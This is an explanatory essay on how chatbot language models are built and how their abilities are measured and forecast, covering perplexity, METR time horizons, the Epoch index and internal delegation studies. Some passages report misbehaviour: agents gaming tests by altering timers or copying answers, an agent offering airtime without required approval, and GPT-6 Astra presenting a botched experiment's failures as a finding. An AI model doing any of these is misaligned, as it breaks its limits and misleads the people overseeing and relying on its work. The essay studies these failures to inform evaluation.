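# What ChatGPT-style language models can and cannot do, and how to forecast their improvement

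## How a chatbot is made and where its abilities come from

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, programs that answer typed requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. The makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) also sell these models as assistants that write software, search the web and do office tasks with little supervision. The models prove theorems, but they also make false statements in fluent prose and fail at tasks that a new employee would manage. Different abilities come from different stages of making a model, so knowing how companies make one helps in judging claims about what it can do now or will soon be able to do.

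### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. "Chocolate" may be one token, while a rare surname may take four. A fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens covers everything the model can read or write, and each token enters the model as a number. The model doesn't receive the letters of "chocolate", which is one reason chatbots used to miscount letters. Companies charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

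The model is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a set of numbers that represent the tokens. Layer after layer, the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. Nearly all language models arrange these layers as a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the calculation for each token use all the tokens before it. The network then outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. To write, the surrounding software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this randomness, the same request can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another.

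Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers start with random weights and have the network predict each symbol of a text from the symbols before it. They compute a loss that measures how poor the predictions were, then adjust the weights to make the actual text more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, without entering any rules of grammar or facts about chemistry. To predict what follows "The capital of Burkina Faso is" well, the network must have stored the fact somewhere, and it predicts the last line of a worked physics problem better if its weights carry out something like the physics. Developers find out what the network can do mostly by trying it, since no one can yet list its abilities by inspecting its weights.

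The usual measure of success at this stage is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. In symbols, for a text of T tokens,

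log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(actual token | all tokens before it).

Suppose a text has three tokens to predict and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0, while a model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 11.5.

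Lower perplexity indicates only better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Scores from models with different token lists also need converting before they can be compared.

### From predictor to assistant

A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, only continues text. In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, Bell recalls that asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a tweet did not work. Bell had to paste in two articles, each followed by a sample tweet, and then the new article, so that a tweet became the likely continuation. OpenAI changed this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which added a second round of training, and the field began to call the two stages "pre-training" and "post-training".

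Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it follow instructions, reason and act. Commonly, people first write good replies to a range of requests, and the model trains on them by the same next-token method used to train the base model. People then compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that this network scores highly. These steps affect how the model answers more than what it knows. It learns to respond to questions with the kind of answers people like, though people sometimes like answers that are false.

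In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and gets a score, and training makes whatever scored well more probable. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and accurately, such as a program with tests or a sum with a known answer. It can also be used outside mathematics and code. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a practice environment of business chores, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, with a simulated customer and working databases. After each attempt, hidden checks inspect the databases. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the results are multiplied to give the score, so a single wrong or unnecessary change makes it zero. Models trained on this score became competitive with leading models on the same set of business tasks, but this result doesn't show how much the training helps on other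 tasks.

Reinforcement learning also changed how models arrive at an answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so a model that must give the result of a long multiplication straight away can do very little calculation first. If it writes out the partial products, it can use them in the next steps. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Early users could get a chatbot to write a short one by asking it to go step by step. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that results from mid-2023 gave the company confidence that it could train models to form their own chains of thought at scale.

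Longer thinking uses more tokens, and companies now sell it as a setting. It reduces some kinds of failure more than others. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated day of office work and tested some of them at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, those models had 30% fewer failures to do something the job required, but only 10% fewer cases of doing something it forbade.

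The last ingredient is software outside the network, often called a harness, that gives the model tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that repeats this loop for many steps, without a person prompting each one, is called an agent. A better harness can make the same weights more useful, and so can running more copies of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for example, describes a mode that starts several subagents to work in parallel. Claims about what "the model" can do are therefore nearly always about a model at a particular effort setting in a particular harness, and a test of one combination may be a poor guide to another.

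According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training helps it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) leans towards a similar view, that the many other methods are mostly ways of using what comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Ivanov estimated how much of the progress comes from the later stages, using 19 reasoning models with openly published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (a single ability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests) from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. With log-perplexity held fixed, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group.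 So about half of the improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%) is not explained by the base model's log-perplexity, and presumably came mostly from post-training and longer thinking. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from OpenAI's published loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

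This is consistent with Raschka's division, since post-training needs a base model to work on. But it does mean that a system built on an old base model can still improve. "It only predicts the next word" describes pretraining fairly well, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the finished system can do.

These stages reached the public one after another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using a model that people had trained to follow instructions. It released GPT-4, a much stronger base model, in March 2023 and o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 offered extended thinking and teams of subagents as settings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Anthropic released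 Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work at less than a third of the cost. Google's Gemini 4 belongs to the same generation.

### Three meanings of "can do"

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the likely start of an era in which AI systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether one agrees depends partly on the evidence and partly on what it means to say that a system "can" do a job.

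In one task from Barres and colleagues, the agent is the programming director of a television station where a network broadcast has displaced a local show. It has to update the listings, send out the new schedule and deal with an advertiser that has lost its slot. The sales manager must agree in writing before anyone offers the advertiser a replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, attempted this task three times. It passed every check once. In the other two attempts, it offered the airtime without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the email had gone out.

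People who read the same result, one success in three runs, may disagree about whether an agent can do the job because they mean different things by "can." If it means "has done it at least once," the answer is yes. If it means "does it dependably," the answer is no, and a station manager would agree. If it means "does it about half the time," three runs are too few to tell. An agent that succeeds half the time gets exactly one success in three runs 37.5% of the time, but an agent that succeeds only one time in ten still does so 24% of the time.

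The gap between these meanings is large. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. At p = 0.5, these chances are 87.5% and 12.5% for three tries. For twenty tries, at least one success is almost certain, while the chance of succeeding every time is about one in a million.

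Across all 100 CoworkerBench tasks, the same GPT-6.2 Astra setup solved 84.0% at least once in three runs, 68.2% on an average run and 50.0% in all three. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed at least once, so the setup should do better on ordinary office work. Language models also played the colleagues, and their behavior was somewhat random, so not all of the variation between runs comes from the agent.

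Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks twenty times, and the gap between two models depended on what counted as success. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, on 51.70%. Claude Opus 5 got 47.53% of the tasks right all twenty times, while Qwen managed only 10.93%, although it had solved 89.35% at least once. The average also doesn't show how failures were spread across tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have got only about 0.03% of them right all twenty times. Instead, it was reliable on nearly half the tasks and failed some or all of its attempts on the rest, so a buyer would want to know which group a given task belongs to.

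Researchers have not settled on names for any of this. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses "capability" to mean at least one success in three tries. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same word for the average success rate. Even "consistency" can mislead, because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it so that an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. It is safer to ask how many tries there were and how many succeeded. Time horizons, a common measure of agents, are usually based on an average success rate of 50%.

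Which meaning matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can catch it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a form a computer can check. For work like that, one success is enough, because the checker rejects the failed attempts and their only cost is the tokens. The advertiser's email had no similar check to reject a failed attempt.

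Occasional success also provides limited evidence about what a model will be able to do later. If a model sometimes gets a task right, reinforcement learning has something to reward, and training can make the model succeed more reliably. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that success over repeated tries neither predicts nor bounds what a model will achieve after more training. It also warns that a record of no successes does not establish that the chance of success is zero. For example, an agent that succeeds one time in ten will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time.

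## Measuring what a model can do today

"Can it program?" has no single answer, but a tester can measure how often a model with a command line and a fixed allowance of tokens fixes a bug that takes a skilled newcomer to the code an hour. The tester picks tasks, has skilled people do them, gives the model the same tools, runs it several times and reports the result as a range. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published its first results from this procedure in March 2025. It expresses them as time horizons, and has also written a good deal about the problems it ran into.

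### Choosing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. The first has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The second, HCAST, supplied 97 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. The third, RE-Bench, supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR had at least one person complete each task to make sure it was possible.

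The need for automatic scoring influenced which tasks were chosen. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation is novel or needs coordination in real time. The average task had about three and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. A time horizon therefore describes fairly clean technical work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude.

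Some benchmark makers keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it distorts comparisons with people, because it selects questions for being hard for models.

Test items can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. People copy a published benchmark into other web pages, developers collect those pages for pretraining, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. The usual sign is that the model scores lower on new questions of the same difficulty. To limit contamination, METR publishes only a small part of its tasks and runs open models only through hosting companies that agree not to keep the data. As a result, outsiders can't inspect most of the tasks.

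A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Their scores then bunch together near the top, and even a large improvement can fail to show. On METR's tasks, saturation made the estimates very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

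A test's answer key can also be wrong. If the key to a multiple-choice test is wrong on one question in twenty, a perfect model gets 95%, and a model that does better has probably learned the errors. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its own test suite, changed 53 and added 73, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that a model could pass by a trick. A tester can find such faults by reading the attempts at tasks that every model fails, or that weak models pass and strong ones fail.

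### Timing skilled people

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

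For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Ordinary averages would also be about 25% higher on METR's data.

Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since a person who gives up after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But people often failed for reasons that had little to do with a task's length, so this adjustment may be too large.

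The choice of people METR times matters more, because they are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make a few real fixes to METR's own software. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The same model's horizon would be much shorter if it were measured against experienced staff.

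For some tasks METR has no usable human time, so it estimates one from similar tasks or from its own trial runs. In the original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the share had grown to 29% in the later suite of 228 tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the long tasks that matter most for the newest models.

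### Running the model

The model should get the same instructions and tools as the people did. METR provides these through a harness, which it first tries out on a separate, smaller set of tasks. The choice of harness can change the result. When METR switched from its own testing software to a widely used package, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR found no statistically significant difference for the other three models in the comparison.

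Too small a token budget can also lower a score, because the model may run out of tokens on a problem it would have solved by thinking for longer or testing its program once more. Signs of this are runs that stop at the limit with no answer submitted, and scores that keep rising as the tester raises the limit. METR checks for it after each set of runs. A score limited by the budget is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so it can't support a claim that the model is unable to do something. A score from a budget that no customer would pay for, however, is a poor guide to everyday use.

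METR ran each model about eight times per task in 2025 and now says it normally does six runs. It also gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks. A model that can make a three-by-three crossword can probably make a five-by-five one, so the second result adds little information. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

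Models also cheat on tests. An agent asked to make a program faster may alter the timer, or copy the expected answer from a file. If one model cheats often, raw pass rates can rank it above a more capable model that doesn't.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own reading to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before the scores become final. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases. It is hard to know how many cases such a review misses.

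### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a human standard. On RE-Bench, for instance, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, h is its 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 0.5. The same formula can also be written as

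ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t),

where p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds by β, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from 5 hours to 10. Kwa and colleagues had some reason to use the logarithm of time, since it accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

Two points are enough to determine the curve. METR's figures for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon of 137 minutes is 5.48 times as long as 25 minutes, or log₂ 5.48 = 2.454 doublings. So

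β = 1.386 / 2.454 = 0.565.

A one-hour task is log₂(137/60) = 1.191 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The logarithm of the odds is therefore 0.565 × 1.191 = 0.673, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.673)) = 0.66.

The prediction is that GPT-5 succeeds on about two one-hour tasks in three. Applied to five example tasks from Kwa and colleagues, the same curve gives these chances:

| Task | Human time | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
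| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Speed up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 26% |

These are averages over tasks of a given length, and the model's chance of success on a particular task may be quite different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a specific one-hour job in mind learns more from having the model try it a few times than from the 66% average.

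The curve is also unreliable at very high success rates. Taken literally, it puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human time, rather than assuming a straight line as METR's formula does. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and follows nearly a straight line elsewhere. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% figure is also uncertain, because where success hardly changes with task length, a small error in the success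 rate moves the 80% point by many minutes. This affects the slope of 0.565, which depends on that point.

To get a range, METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own results, fits the curve again, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. For GPT-5, the original estimate was 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281. With the revised tasks of January 2026, the estimate rose to 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. If the curve's slope stayed the same, the predicted success rate on a one-hour task becomes 74%, with a range of 63% to 84% across the interval.

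Adding long tasks makes the estimates much less uncertain. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Comparisons between models are also more reliable than the horizons themselves. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the order of the models may well be right.

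METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by a modest 14%. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long list of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who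 remembers the earlier ones.

### The tasks of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart, the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. METR added a last model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May.

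*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's results on a new set of tasks. METR added tasks that it expects would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On the coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but they did worse where the work called for judgement.

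*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 50% horizon of 27 hours is shorter than that, at a little over three eight-hour days. A 40-hour task is 0.57 doublings longer, so a model with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would succeed about 42% of the time. The report is therefore roughly right if "can finish" means "finishes fairly often". Tasks would have to be much shorter for the model to succeed 80% of the time. In the original study, the 80% horizons were about a fifth of the 50% ones, and the same ratio would now give an 80% horizon of between five and six hours.

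The week is also how long the work would take a newcomer to the software. On the few small fixes METR compared, the software's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Those fixes can't establish that the advantage holds on tasks this long, but if it did, maintainers would need between 1.5 and 5.4 hours for the 27-hour task. That would still be useful work to hand over, but much less than an experienced engineer produces in a week.

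The reliability of the 27-hour figure depends heavily on the human times for the longest tasks, most of which METR had to estimate in its previous suite. If the new times were off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The finding that models usually match or beat the people METR tested doesn't have this weakness, because it compares the models' results directly with the people's.

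### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks have no human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, needs only the models' scores. Like METR's curve, it builds on item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. In the ECI, models take the place of pupils and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

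score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch starts from a large table of scores with many gaps, since no one runs every model on every benchmark. It then looks for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces those scores.

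Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 130, benchmark B has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 should score 73% on A and 27% on B. If another model was tested only on B and scored 50%, its ability must be 150. Both models can go on the same scale even if the first was tested only on A, provided that enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to establish how difficult each benchmark is.

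As models improve and saturate the easier benchmarks, their positions on the index come to depend on a small number of hard ones. In the example, a model that improves from 160 to 180 goes from 73% to 95% on B but only from 95% to 99% on A, a change that a few errors in the answer key could hide. Contamination and cheating also affect the index, because Epoch can only combine the scores it has.

The units are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch has to set the scale by convention. Nguyen and Fithian think the main trade-off with METR's method is that Epoch can combine many benchmarks but gets a number that is harder to interpret. A two-hour horizon at least refers to a kind of task, whereas the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov measured for the best open models means only that their scores rose at that rate on Epoch's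 scale. Ten points near the top of the scale needn't represent as much practical improvement as ten points near the bottom.

A model's abilities are also more uneven than a single number can show. The models in Kwa and colleagues' study did tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between them. But part of this came from long tasks being hard for every model, and after allowing for length the correlation was 0.40. With a correlation that low, one model could easily be better at security and another at data analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest ECI scores, according to Hong (2026). Someone choosing between them for a particular job will probably learn more from the few benchmarks closest to that job than from the index.

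### What harder tests cost

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. If the model passes every task up to 30 hours long, the tester knows only that the model's horizon is longer than that. So the test has to include tasks longer than the best model can manage, and someone has to do those tasks first.

METR has typically made about four human attempts per task. For 50 new tasks of 40 hours each, four attempts would take up to 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work. That is three times the human effort in METR's original study. At $100 an hour, 8,000 hours would cost $800,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks or running a model. If people failed as often as they did on METR's earlier tasks, about half of those hours would produce no usable completion time.

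Even after the tasks are built, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because its infrastructure breaks and runs have to be restarted. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no horizon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a suite that takes half a year to build may have to be used on models two generations newer than those it was designed for.

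Testers can save money by estimating how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it, as METR did for 26 of its 31 long tasks in January, but this makes the top of the scale less certain. They can't save much on scoring. An automatic scorer for a 40-hour project has to accept every sound solution and reject every trick, including some that its designer never thought of. METR's original 170 tasks were mostly far shorter than 40 hours, and it still removed or changed 68 of them in its January revision.

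## Checking test scores against real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, but much paid work has neither. A manager might describe the job in two sentences, leave the files in several places, and have someone with experience decide whether the result is good enough. An employer therefore can't infer from a 27-hour time horizon on METR's tasks how many of its own 27-hour jobs an agent would finish. It can find out most directly by giving agents its own work and counting how much of it people accept. OpenAI and Epoch AI both tried this in 2026 with their own staff's work, and the agents did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested.

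### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate of success without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model for its users.

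METR's curve would have predicted higher success rates. A model with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would succeed on about 86% of three-hour tasks and 77% of six-hour ones. Not all of OpenAI's researchers were using such a model, but the difference is large enough to need explaining.

OpenAI's method for calculating its figures may be part of the explanation. An earlier report from 6 September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the method used then. An AI agent classified the researchers' tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

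Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The success rate over all 100 could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The classifier can also make mistakes, such as counting code as a success because it ran correctly, even though the researcher later threw it away.

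"Without human intervention" is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and that change alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and never improve. If routine tasks made up 26% of those delegated in March and 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%. The mix could shift like this if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of it.

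But people who come to trust agents also give them harder work, which pushes the figures down. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI's researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Both effects probably influenced the published figures, so agents may have improved by more or less than those figures suggest.

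Delegation affects the success rate itself as well as its trend. Researchers keep some tasks for themselves, presumably often because they expect an agent to fail, so agents would probably finish fewer than 46% of all the two-to-four-hour tasks in the job. Anthropic's measure includes the work that people keep. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

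Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the person notices and does the task from scratch. At 46% success, the expected time is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.4 hours, which saves about a fifth. The expected time is 1.4 hours at 79% success and three hours at 25%, where delegating saves nothing.

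An employer can avoid most of the selection problem by choosing the tasks before anyone considers which ones an agent might manage, for example by taking the last thirty jobs a team completed. The agent gets what the person had at the start but can't access the finished work, and whoever normally approves the work judges the result. Thirty jobs give only a rough estimate, since 20 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 49% and 81%. That is still enough to distinguish an agent that can do most of the work from one that can do hardly any of it.

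### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI's procedure is similar, but it uses a chosen set of regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In February, senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of Ho's own work to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round in October, with six leading models and five categories of task. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as the staff do. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

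Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

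A reviewer may have to do a lot of work to find a model's mistake. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have been misled, and would have had to check the settings to find the mistake. Fable 5.1's failure on a design task was much easier to see. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but produced a crowded chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

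In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own index, the ECI. None met the employee standard. A buyer who chose the top model on the index would still have needed someone to correct its work.

The finding that no model met the standard depends partly on which tasks Epoch keeps. Epoch had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch continues to remove tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready, and the removed tasks will be the better record of progress. Epoch is also a small research organization, and a company with more routine work might find more tasks to hand over to models.

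### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that the best-known forecasts greatly overestimate AI. He compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon for the same models. One converts a model's ECI score into a horizon on METR's scale, and the other comes from real work inside the company that made the model. The ECI-based estimate is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

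Naam also estimates from the ECI that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes.

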